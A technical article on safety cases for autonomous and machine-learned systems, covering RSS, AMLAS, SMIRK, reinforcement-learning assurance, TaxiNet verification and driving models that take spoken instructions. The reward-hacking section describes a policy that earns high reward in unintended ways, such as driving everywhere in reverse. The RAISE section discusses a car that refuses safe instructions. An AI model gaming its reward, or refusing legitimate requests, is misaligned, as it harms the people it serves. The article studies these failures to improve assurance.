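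Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating domain into many small ones, each with its own limits on conditions such as friction and slope. The car could then keep a long gap on an icy hill and a short one on a dry, level road. This makes the rules less restrictive without weakening the proof for each small domain. However, the car must recognise which domain it is in, so part of the safety case now depends on how well it understands its surroundings instead of how it decides what to do.

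### Blame and safety

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, which is a weaker goal than preventing harm. In one of its designers' examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches the crossing on green. The car may continue at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible.

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. Even if the car responds in half a second, doesn't accelerate in that time and then brakes hard at 8 m/s², it needs 21.6 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at 18 km/h. RSS did not require the car to slow down on the approach, but if it had slowed to 10 m/s, it would have stopped in about 11 metres.

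The designers of RSS can reply that two of their rules require a car to brake for people who enter the road without priority, if there is room, and to avoid any accident it can. Those duties prevent many collisions for which the car would not be to blame, but here they begin when the pedestrian steps out, which is too late. The designers could also fairly say that traffic would stop if cars slowed for everyone on the pavement. How much a car should slow down depends on how often people step out, which RSS does not take into account.

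Even when RSS is used only to assign blame, it can do so badly if a vehicle departs from the proper response and other road users benefit, according to *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025).

A safety case can use RSS to support the claim that a car does not cause collisions as long as other road users stay within the assumed limits. The safety case also needs a separate claim about how often people exceed those limits and how much harm results, because a car could satisfy RSS and still fail an acceptance criterion based on injuries.

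### Exceptional situations

Some of the hardest decisions arise outside the ordinary traffic that written rules describe. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, gives the examples of an ambulance that needs a robotaxi to clear a junction and a police officer who waves traffic through against the signal. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Texas had already moved to tighten its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. In June, EMS1 reported that operators there would need licences and emergency response plans (*Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

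RSS does not help here, because its proof concerns only collisions. A robotaxi that blocks a fire station's exit breaks none of RSS's five rules, but someone may die because the fire engine arrives late.

Tsipursky wants manufacturers to identify such situations in advance, show what the vehicle will do in each, and define when a person with authority can override its normal behaviour. He would also limit what a remote helper may authorise. His proposal is a sensible extension of the rules, but it includes a safe default action for situations outside the vehicle's normal rules. The obvious default is to stop, which is hazardous when the car is in an ambulance's way. The developer has to list "remains stationary in the path of an emergency vehicle" as a hazardous scenario, write a rule that makes the car move aside, and rank that rule above the one for red lights, because the car may have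 to pass a red light to clear the way.

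## Evidence for components that are learned from data

When a component learns from data, engineers cannot support the second and third premises by inspecting its rules. The safety case must instead show that the component's requirements state what it must do for the system to be safe, that the data reflect the operating domain, that the component meets its requirements on data it was not trained on, and that it still meets them after engineers install it.

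### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's AMLAS guidance divides the work of assuring a machine-learned component into six stages, each with an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes what each stage produces and which claim it supports.

| Stage | What it produces | Claim it supports |
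|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The system safety requirements that apply to the component | The component satisfies these requirements in its operating domain |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness | They preserve the intent of the system requirements |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, and separate data for development, internal tests and verification | The data are sufficient to develop and check the model |
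| 4. Training | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The development method is suitable, and the model passes the internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Independent test results and, where feasible, mathematical proofs | The model meets its requirements on inputs that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, integration tests and plans for monitoring | The installed component satisfies the system requirements |

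The stage 1 claim is the top claim, and the other stages support it. It rests on the assumption that the developer has already found the right system requirements, so AMLAS cannot make up for a missed hazard.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector for stop signs in images from a car's camera. In stage 1, they require it to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, to report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

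Stage 2 replaces these three limits with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are right and how well its boxes fit. It is convenient for training, but a detector could partly make up for missed signs by making very few false reports, so the developer has to show that a score of 0.90 implies all three original limits are met. The score must also hold across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.

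The data requirements in stage 3 cover four properties:

- **Relevance.** The images should resemble those from the car's own camera on British roads. If they come from Germany, the developer has to remove signs that Britain doesn't use.
- **Completeness.** The images should cover every viable combination of conditions. The ranges in the example allow 1,728 combinations, some of which may be impossible. The example data have too little heavy rain, so the developer adds synthetic images.
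- **Accuracy.** Each label should be correct, and each box should contain the whole sign.
- **Balance.** Each type of sign should have enough examples.

In stage 4, the developers train many models and choose the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false reports. A separate team then tests that model on deliberately difficult images, such as half-hidden signs in fog and poor light. In stage 6, the car's computer stores the model's numbers less precisely than the development computer, which could make the detector worse. The team therefore repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware.

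### SMIRK, a complete published case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present what they believe is the first complete application of AMLAS by people outside York. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system for a simulated car. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from the training data. If the object passes both checks and meets a few simple rules, the car brakes as hard as it can.

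According to the hazard analysis, SMIRK could cause harm by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but has no chance to counteract ghost braking.

The operating domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road through open fields, in clear daylight and with no other traffic. It meets at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

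All the images come from the simulator. Borg and colleagues used eight human figures and ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. They also ran 100 scenarios with five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, that should not trigger braking. They trained the networks on three of the figures and kept another three (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker) for verification, so the networks could not pass by memorising people.

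Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 verification images.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

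Without the anomaly detector, the pedestrian detector exceeded the limit on false detections, partly because it misclassified pyramids as pedestrians. The anomaly detector rejected every geometric shape but also some pedestrians, which raised the number of missed detections within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets all its requirements.

Their figures don't fully support this. The last row of the table has two limits because the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, while the test report uses 3%. The 2.3% result meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

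The average also hides a problem with one figure, the construction worker, who accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses in Borg and colleagues' breakdown by type of person. All the extra misses occur within 50 metres, where he appears in about 29,000 images. The complete component therefore misses him in about 9% of these images, although the limit for pedestrians as a whole is 7%. Borg and colleagues examined the children separately, as the most troublesome group, but not the worker. He may look less like the three figures in the training data. If so, a check meant to prevent ghost braking would make SMIRK worse at detecting people who dress unusually.

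Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in the simulator. They chose 25 scenarios from the 2,430 possible combinations of figure, position, speed and angle, so that every pair of values appeared in at least one scenario. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake for the shape in any of the 13 scenarios that had one.

In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 40 km/h to 11 km/h before impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards the car, which barely slowed and hit them at 58 km/h. Both tests count as passes because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent, and SMIRK braked as soon as the radar reported the danger. But a car that brakes hard for a tenth of a second loses nearly 3 km/h, so in the worse collision the report must have come almost at the moment of impact.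 The test measured how quickly SMIRK braked after the radar's report, but not how late that report came.

Borg and colleagues say nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would apply to one, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change most. The simulated fields contain only scripted objects, so the networks had few chances to mistake other things for people. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and every shape had a simple spherical one. The case also leaves out how SMIRK would interact with a car's other driver assistance systems. Even with these restrictions, the argument needed 34 items of evidence and documentation.

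### AMLAS-RL

AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a component tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns a policy (a mapping from situations to actions) that earns a high total reward. A single action may have no right answer, since turning left can be safe or dangerous depending on what follows. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS for reinforcement learning.

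The scoping stage stays the same, but the others change:

- **Safety requirements** apply to sequences of actions. If the component fully controls the system, they may be identical to the system's requirements. Developers mark those that conflict with the goal, because the reward will have to balance them.
- **Data management** produces plans for training, internal testing and verification in place of fixed datasets. The four data properties now apply to whatever generates the experience, which is usually a simulator.
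- **Training** includes the design of the reward, which developers record in the log.
- **Verification** has to measure safety separately from the reward and concentrate on dangerous situations.
- **Deployment** includes a log of errors that covers the sequence of events before each failure.

Their example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It has to reach its destination within 250 timesteps, before its energy runs out. On the way there are one obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage the goods. A collision would end the mission and put the people who recover the vehicle at risk. The vehicle must reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, collide in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 timesteps of any mission in unsafe zones.

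The developers trained the policy in Safety-Gymnasium, a simulator, and placed every object at random in each run. The policy receives 48 distance readings and sets the speed of each wheel. It earns a reward for getting closer to the destination, and loses 0.1 points for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 points for a collision.

In 1,000 internal trials, the policy met all three limits when judged by average time in unsafe zones. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and 250 more starting 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour and calculated the probabilities from this model.

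| Measure | Limit | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the destination | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions that end in a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Near the obstacle, the policy missed two of its three limits. Imrie and colleagues therefore don't accept it for deployment and recommend going back to the data stage to revise the plans. The random trials alone would have given no reason to reject the policy.

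Even the passing results leave doubt about whether the system meets its requirements. With 500 trials, the margin of error on 60.8% is about 4 percentage points, so the true success rate could well be below 60%. The margin on the failing result of 57.6% is about 6 points, so that failure is uncertain too. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the test results include only an average. If half the missions spent 31 timesteps in the zones and half spent none, the average would be 15.5 and half the missions would break the requirement.

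### Retraining a policy for sepsis treatment

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) started from an existing policy that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They planned for a doctor to choose a dose, then see the policy's recommendation, then make the final decision.

A team of two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers applied guidewords such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect" to the delivery of vasopressors. They identified six hazards, including a sudden change between one dose and the next. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. The team traced this hazard to 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube to a doctor who trusts bad advice. Five lay in the policy's design and training: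 its patient data, reward, cost function, settings and training examples. The team wrote a requirement for each of these five and an overall requirement that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice".

They then found the largest change between consecutive doses for each of 2,160 test patients. A change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute counted as hazardous.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with a hazardous change |
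|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) |
| Modified policy | 170 (8%) |

Modifying and retraining the policy removed more than three quarters of the hazardous changes it recommended. The modified policy still recommends a hazardous change for 8% of patients, compared with 3% for the clinicians, and whether those rates are "close" is a matter of judgement. The study used hospital records and no patient received the recommended doses, so it measured recommendations and not harm.

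### Data that do not represent the domain

A component can pass every test and still fail in use if the test data differ from real operating conditions. Developers can partly address this risk by comparing the data with the operating domain. For example, Borg and colleagues compared their data with Swedish accident statistics. Children make up 12.5% of their data, and people under 20 account for 12% of fatal pedestrian accidents.

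A large set of images may contain little variety. SMIRK's 208,884 verification images show only three people. If a detector failed on one in ten kinds of pedestrian, it would still have a 73% chance of passing on three randomly chosen pedestrians, however many images of them the developer produced. Better evidence would come from images of many different people in many places, recorded by the vehicle's own sensors, with separate results for each group.

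Borg and colleagues report that very similar scenarios can have considerably different results in two simulators, so data from a simulator also need to be tested against the real world. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat their example with a physical robot for this reason. None of these checks can reveal a condition that nobody thought to record, so this part of the objection remains.

### Wrong labels

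Labels are easier to check. Paterson and colleagues suggest training the people who label images and inspecting random samples of their work. If an inspector checks 3,000 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

Whoever inspects the labels needs a better source than the original image. If both the labeller and the detector overlook a pedestrian in the shadows, the test counts the detector's miss as correct. Comparing the labels with lidar data recorded at the same moment could expose some of these cases.

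Labels from a simulator avoid human error but can still distort test results. In one SMIRK image, a single pixel of the pedestrian, below the visible arm, probably made the labelled box much larger. The detector found the person but drew a smaller box, and the test counted this as a false detection.

In medicine, there may be no correct label. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to AI Clinician, the sepsis system that Burton and colleagues discuss. They had to define unsafe treatment for low blood pressure, but doctors have no agreed threshold for "low". The researchers therefore repeated their comparison with clinicians across a range of thresholds. This shows whether a result depends on the threshold, but cannot establish which threshold is right.

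### Rewards that omit what matters

A policy can earn a high reward in a way its developers did not want, a problem known as reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which might be dangerous for its cargo. Their own reward function makes the questionable choice of penalizing 100 timesteps in unsafe zones as much as one collision. It also has no term for the 20-timestep limit, so it penalizes the twenty-first timestep no more than the first.

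Developers can measure each hazard separately from the reward, as Jia and colleagues did with sudden dose changes, and then add a penalty for any hazard they find. AI Clinician's original reward depended only on whether the patient survived for 90 days. Festor and colleagues defined four kinds of unsafe decision, such as giving a patient with low blood pressure little or no treatment, and added a penalty of 30 points for each.

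Clinicians had made 21,489 such decisions across 984,269 points in the records. The original system recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, a reduction of about 6%. A penalty therefore discourages unsafe decisions but doesn't rule them out. Festor and colleagues counted these decisions in the training data, so the figures don't show how the system would treat new patients. The clinicians may also have had good reasons that the records omit, such as the patient being otherwise fairly well.

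Someone also has to check that the reward and the tests match what the developers intended. As printed, the reward formula for the delivery vehicle subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions, and one of the properties for the simplified model requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that these mistakes are only in the paper, but they would be serious in the code. An independent reviewer can catch such mistakes, but a harm missing from both the reward and the list of hazards is harder to find, and no test result can rule it out.

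### A correct process with a bad result

A developer could complete all six stages and still produce an unsafe component. The sepsis study nearly demonstrates this. Jia and colleagues judged that the original policy met all five of their detailed requirements, for things such as its reward and training data. They could have assumed from this that it also met the overall requirement, but they measured the dose changes and found hazardous ones for 35% of patients.

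Results for the finished component best answer this objection, especially when they come from people who did not build it and who look for situations where it is likely to fail. The trials near the obstacle provided such results for the delivery vehicle. SMIRK also had an independent test team, but the problem with the construction worker is visible only in a breakdown of the results that the final verdict did not take into account. Other people can find the problem because Borg and colleagues published their results in such detail.

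Some evidence becomes available only after deployment. Paterson and colleagues describe an AMLAS case for a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Once the system was in clinical use, its developers discovered that it could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard they had missed during design. They then reassessed the original hazard analysis.

It is not yet known whether AMLAS makes components safer. Paterson and colleagues say that published studies give some evidence that people can apply it, and that they are still evaluating how well it produces a clear safety case. They also list unsolved problems, including how to define precise measures for safety requirements and justify the four data properties from a safety perspective. A more direct test would compare similar components developed with and without AMLAS, judged by failures that neither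 team knew about in advance.

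## Safe decisions from an imperfect picture of the world

The second premise allows for some errors in a system's picture of the world, but the third covers only what the system does when the picture is right. The first half of the fourth premise must therefore require the system to stay safe even when the picture is wrong.

### Two sound claims that leave a gap

Suppose a developer has good evidence that a car's estimate of the speed of the vehicle ahead is never wrong by more than 3 m/s, and that the car never hits that vehicle if it keeps the distance that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires. Even if both claims are true, the car can still crash, because the proof behind RSS assumes exact speeds.

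With the example values from the RSS calculation, a car at 15 m/s needs a gap of about 25.7 metres behind another car at the same speed. Suppose the system estimates that the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s when its actual speed is 12 m/s. The car ahead can then stop in 9 metres instead of 14, so the required gap is about 30.8 metres, 5 metres more than the system keeps. If the car ahead brakes as hard as the formula allows, the car behind may hit it at about 23 km/h, even though the speed estimate was within its stated limit and the car behind followed its rule.

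The developer can repair this argument by subtracting 3 m/s from every estimate before applying the formula. When the system estimates 15 m/s, it then keeps the distance the formula gives for 12 m/s, and the two claims together rule out a collision. This adds 5 metres to the distance.

The same fix works for any error with a known limit, but missing a vehicle entirely is an error without one. If the car ahead is absent from the belief state, the system doesn't apply the formula to it. The developer then has to find out how often such errors happen, how long they last, and what the system does while they last.

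### Following an error round the loop

Closed-loop analysis traces how a perception error affects the system's decision, then its movement, and then what its sensors record next. A test on a fixed set of images can't do this, because the system's actions don't change the next image.

Sometimes the loop helps to reveal an error. In the example above, the gap shrinks by 3 metres every second, so a system that measures distance well soon has evidence that its speed estimate is wrong. The loop can also lead to further errors, if the first one takes the vehicle somewhere its perception is less accurate.

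Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet looks at a camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is heading. A controller steers accordingly. The network and the camera are too complicated to analyse directly, so the researchers replaced both with a table of probabilities:

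1. They divided the aircraft's position into five classes (centre, near left, far left, near right and far right) and its heading into three (straight, left and right).
2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and headings, and counted how often it gave each answer for each true class. Engineers call such a table of counts a confusion matrix.
3. They turned the counts into probabilities. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 images. TaxiNet reported straight in 4,748 of them, left in 2,139 and right in 148, which gives 67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1%.
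4. They combined these probabilities with the controller's rules and a simple model of the aircraft's motion. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one.
5. They used a model checker to calculate the probability that an aircraft that starts on the line and heading straight leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the line) or turns more than 35 degrees from it.

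The published probabilities are detailed enough to follow one accident by hand.

| Step | True state of the aircraft | Wrong action | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Centre, heading straight | Turns right | 27% |
| 2 | Near right, heading right | Keeps its heading | 20% |
| 3 | Far right, heading right | Keeps its heading and leaves the taxiway | 17% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 0.9%, which is almost the whole risk of leaving the taxiway within three steps. The equivalent accident on the left is less than a hundredth as likely. TaxiNet recognises 96% of leftward headings but only 52% of rightward ones, so the controller corrects a mistaken left turn 97% of the time and a mistaken right turn 76% of the time. TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy of 70% does not show this difference.

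TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position correctly in 84% of images taken on the centreline but in only 36% of those taken at the far right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this is because its training images mostly show an aircraft following the line. A mistake that steers the aircraft away from the centreline therefore makes another mistake more likely, and leaves less room for it.

The researchers then added a check on the network's internal activity that rejects images likely to mislead the network, after which the system takes another picture. The check rejected 18% of the images and reduced the probability of the three-step accident from 0.9% to about 0.4%. However, the model assumes each new picture is independent of the last, while a dirty lens would spoil both.

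The model checker calculated the probabilities for 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. Calculating how uncertain the result is, given the limited number of images, is much harder, and that calculation could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

### Bright and dark taxiways

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their images represent the conditions of use and that those conditions do not change. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues examined changes in light. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They then built a separate model for each condition. The next table gives the highest probability that an aircraft strays too far within 40 steps if it is at least 90% likely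 to start on the line and heading straight.

| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 37% |
| Dark throughout | 55% |
| All images pooled | 31% |

The pooled figure is about ten times the true figure for a bright taxiway and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. Real darkness lasts, but pooling treats the light as if it changed at random from one step to the next, so that a good image soon follows a bad one. This is the same mistake as treating ten missed detections of one pedestrian as independent, and splitting the data by lighting only partly corrects it.

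Even 3% would be far too high for an airport, but the developer can act on the comparison by restricting the system to good light or collecting more dark images for training.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for combining results from separate stretches of taxiing. If the probability of an error in each stretch is at most e, the probability of an error in k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − e)^k, whatever the order of the lighting conditions. For ten stretches at 1% each, that is 9.6%. The rule holds only if every error-free stretch leaves the aircraft in at least as good a position as the analysis of the next stretch assumes. Otherwise, a bright stretch could leave the aircraft at the far right, and the next stretch would start from a worse position than anyone had analysed. The two claims about the following car could not be combined for much the same reason, since one did not establish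 what the other assumed.

### Conservative perception models

Probabilities estimated from a finite set of images can be too optimistic. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore replace each estimate with a range wide enough to contain the true probability. In their example, a car has to brake for a stationary obstacle, which its software either detects or misses in each frame. They build the model in three steps.

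1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example 5 metres wide.
2. They count the detections in each bin and calculate a confidence interval. To be 95% sure that all of 20 intervals are right, they need 99.75% confidence in each.
3. They widen each interval, because the chance of detection can change within a bin. One of their simulated detectors notices the obstacle 62% of the time at 30 metres but 38% of the time at 40. A narrow interval around the average of 50% would be wrong at both ends of that bin. They fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes across the bin.

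A model checker then finds the lowest and highest probabilities of a safe stop that the ranges allow. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true probability lies between the two.

They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with YOLO11, a widely used object detector. They collected 181,000 detection results from drives towards a parked car and used them to predict how often the braking system would stop in time. In 500 other runs that started at 20 m/s and 50 metres away, the car crashed 330 times. The predicted range contained the observed rate for every bin width they tried. An older method, which used neither confidence intervals nor widening, failed to predict the observed rate at any of those widths.

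"Conservative" therefore describes only the estimate. The car itself crashed in two runs out of three, and a developer who used the older method would have had the wrong figure for how dangerous it was. Caution also has a drawback, because wide bins produce a wide range of answers, which may be true but too vague to compare with an acceptance criterion.

The proof assumes that, within each bin, the fitted curve varies at least as much as the true chance of detection. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their experiments, and leave the theory to future work. The assumption would fail for a detector with a narrow blind spot, say between 22 and 23 metres, because a smooth curve would miss the drop in detection. The proof also requires the model of the brakes and the car's motion to include everything the real car can do.

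Another reason for doubt is that the 181,000 results are not independent, since they come from only 500 drives. They also all show the same obstacle, a red Toyota Prius, so the guarantee does not cover how the detector would respond to a different one, such as an overturned lorry.

### Hazards the model cannot represent

A system's probabilities are calibrated if the things it rates 90% likely turn out to be true 90% of the time. Calibration is useful because a car can slow down when its estimates are uncertain. But *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model has no way to represent.

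The TaxiNet analysis uses a model with five positions and three headings, but no state for a baggage tractor parked on the taxiway. Even if the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway is exactly right, it does not include the risk of hitting a tractor. More images of empty taxiways would make the estimate more precise, but it would still leave out that risk.

The problem also affects systems that estimate their own reliability while running. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) calculate a live confidence score for a self-parking car's object detector. The score accounts for conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and the angle of the sun, which they identified by working back from hazards to their causes. The part of the score that depends on surroundings leaves out any condition this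 analysis missed. A mirrored wall is not on their list, for example, so that part would be the same with or without one.

A developer can give the model an extra category for "something else", which is useful because a car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. But calibrating that category would require data on how often unlisted things turn up, and nobody thought to record them.

### Driving without a belief state

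All these methods compare perception's output with the actual surroundings, but some driving systems produce no perception output for the assessor to compare. In an end-to-end system, a neural network learns to turn sensor data directly into driving. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes one such system, Wayve's AV2.0, in which a single network performs every driving task. A vision-language-action model also takes instructions in ordinary language, such as "turn left here", and can generate explanations of what it is doing.

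If such a car hits a pedestrian, an engineer may be unable to tell whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and drove on. The repair depends on which happened, as it did for the robot in the corridor. The missing information is a bigger problem before deployment. Because the car doesn't output what it perceives, the assessor can't build a confusion matrix, count hazardous misperceptions, or check whether the car keeps a safe distance for the speeds it estimates. The assessor can only compare scenes with the car's actions.

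The car's own explanations, such as "slowing down for a pedestrian", may be a poor substitute for reports from a belief state. *SimLingo* (2025) compared versions of one of these systems trained with and without tasks that required it to comment on its driving and answer questions about the scene. These tasks made no difference to how well it drove. A network can evidently learn to describe a scene without driving any differently, so a correct description is weak evidence that the action depended on it.

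Training SimLingo to match different instructions to different actions in the same scene did improve its driving slightly. This training ties the language more closely to the driving. An assessor could apply the same idea by removing a pedestrian from a simulated scene and checking that both the explanation and the car's speed change.

### Accepting and rejecting instructions

Instructions can create additional hazards, such as when a passenger tells the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RAISE for arguing that a car handles instructions safely, and applies it to SimLingo.

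The method starts with hazard analysis and risk assessment, a standard procedure in the car industry that rates hazards by how severe, likely and controllable they are. Yu and colleagues list five functions that SimLingo should perform, including processing camera information, reaching its destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They also list nine situations, such as intersections, overtaking and reversing, and work out what could happen in each if a function failed. Then they add "safe events", the outcomes they expect when the car follows a suitable instruction.

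From this they derive two argument templates in Goal Structuring Notation, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both split the claim by situation, because the same words can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The context stated for this claim includes the CARLA simulator in which SimLingo runs, the camera it uses as its sensor, and the random behavior of other vehicles and pedestrians. In this method, the developer looks in the system's documentation for evidence to support the lowest claims.

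The pair of claims is well chosen, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the claim about dangerous ones and fail only the other claim. Yu and colleagues justify that other claim mainly by the need to reach the destination without collecting penalty points in the simulator. A better reason on a real road is that refusing can itself cause harm. If a passenger is choking and tells the car to pull over, it should pull over. RAISE gives safe events no risk rating, so a developer who followed it exactly would have no measure of how serious such a refusal would be.

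Both claims depend on perception. The car can reject "reverse" for the right reason only if it detects the person behind it. If it does not reverse in 100 trials with a pedestrian there, it may have detected the pedestrian each time, or it may never reverse even when the area is clear. The assessor can distinguish these explanations only by repeating the trials without the pedestrian, and must also check that the camera covers the area behind the car.

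The case study shows how to construct the argument, but someone would still have to measure how often SimLingo makes the right choice in each of the nine situations. The argument's context also limits the top claim to a simulator, and random pedestrians are a poor model of real ones, who watch the car and react to it. Yu and colleagues plan to extend the templates to ambiguous or hostile instructions, conflicts between different kinds of input, and uncertainty. A developer would need all of these extensions for a car on the road, where a passenger may mumble "not left" and the car may register only "left".

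### Adding a world model for inspection

Two proposals from autumn 2026 would give assessors something to inspect. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) recommends using large learned models to fill in an explicit world model, not to control the vehicle directly. This world model is symbolic, meaning it lists objects, their properties and the relations between them in a form people and programs can read. The system then plans from this list.

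Zheng and colleagues want each entry in the system's picture of the world to include a classification, such as "pedestrian", along with the evidence for it, the place and time for which it holds, how uncertain it is, and the conditions under which the classifier is reliable. "Unknown" should be an allowed classification. Engineers could then measure how many combinations of objects and relations their tests have covered, and write runtime checks in terms of the same objects and relations. When they replaced a network, they might need to show only that the new one provides the rest of the system with the same guarantees as the old one.

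The September proposal by Ma and colleagues concerns what a world model should contain. Their example is a car turning left across traffic with its view partly blocked. Usually nobody is behind the obstruction, so a model trained to predict the likeliest future may leave out the occasional pedestrian. Ma and colleagues would also train the model to predict risk and the room for recovery, so that it keeps any plausible future that could change the decision. Their test removes one possible future and checks whether the car's preference among waiting, creeping forward and turning changes. The model would pass its predictions, its uncertainty and any unsupported assumptions to a separate safety filter.

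Zheng and colleagues offer a better record for an assessor to read, and Ma and colleagues offer a better rule for deciding what belongs in it. A combined design could apply the removal test to entries in a readable list. However, both papers set out research programmes, and neither shows that a vehicle built this way is safer.

An explicit world model can also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that if it omits a pedestrian, later reasoning may be formally correct about a world that does not exist. A proof that the planner never drives into a listed pedestrian does not cover one missing from the list. The developer still needs all the evidence for the second premise, but the explicit model makes it clear where to collect it. The planner must also depend only on the list. If it receives the raw images as well, it can act on things the list doesn't show, and the assessor again has to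 guess what its decisions are based on.

### Whether the argument needs the split

Zheng and colleagues think that a detailed model of a complete learning-based system is generally too complicated to build and verify. They want engineers to prove properties of smaller parts and combine the results. Splitting the system also reduces testing. The study of a detector approaching a stopped car needed only 1,546 test frames to support an upper limit of about 1 crash in 10,000 approaches. Testing only whole approaches would take about 30,000 of them without a crash to support the same limit.

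However, the frames support the limit only if misses are independent and the tracker and brakes behave as the analysis assumes. The 30,000 approaches need neither assumption, although they must still represent real use. Splitting a system replaces some of the testing with assumptions about how its parts fit together, and the following car shows how easily one of those assumptions can be wrong.

Defenders of end-to-end systems can add that separating perception from planning loses information. A planner that receives only "pedestrian, 20 metres" cannot take into account that the person is looking at a phone. An inspectable belief state does not prevent accidents either, since the Uber vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg had one.

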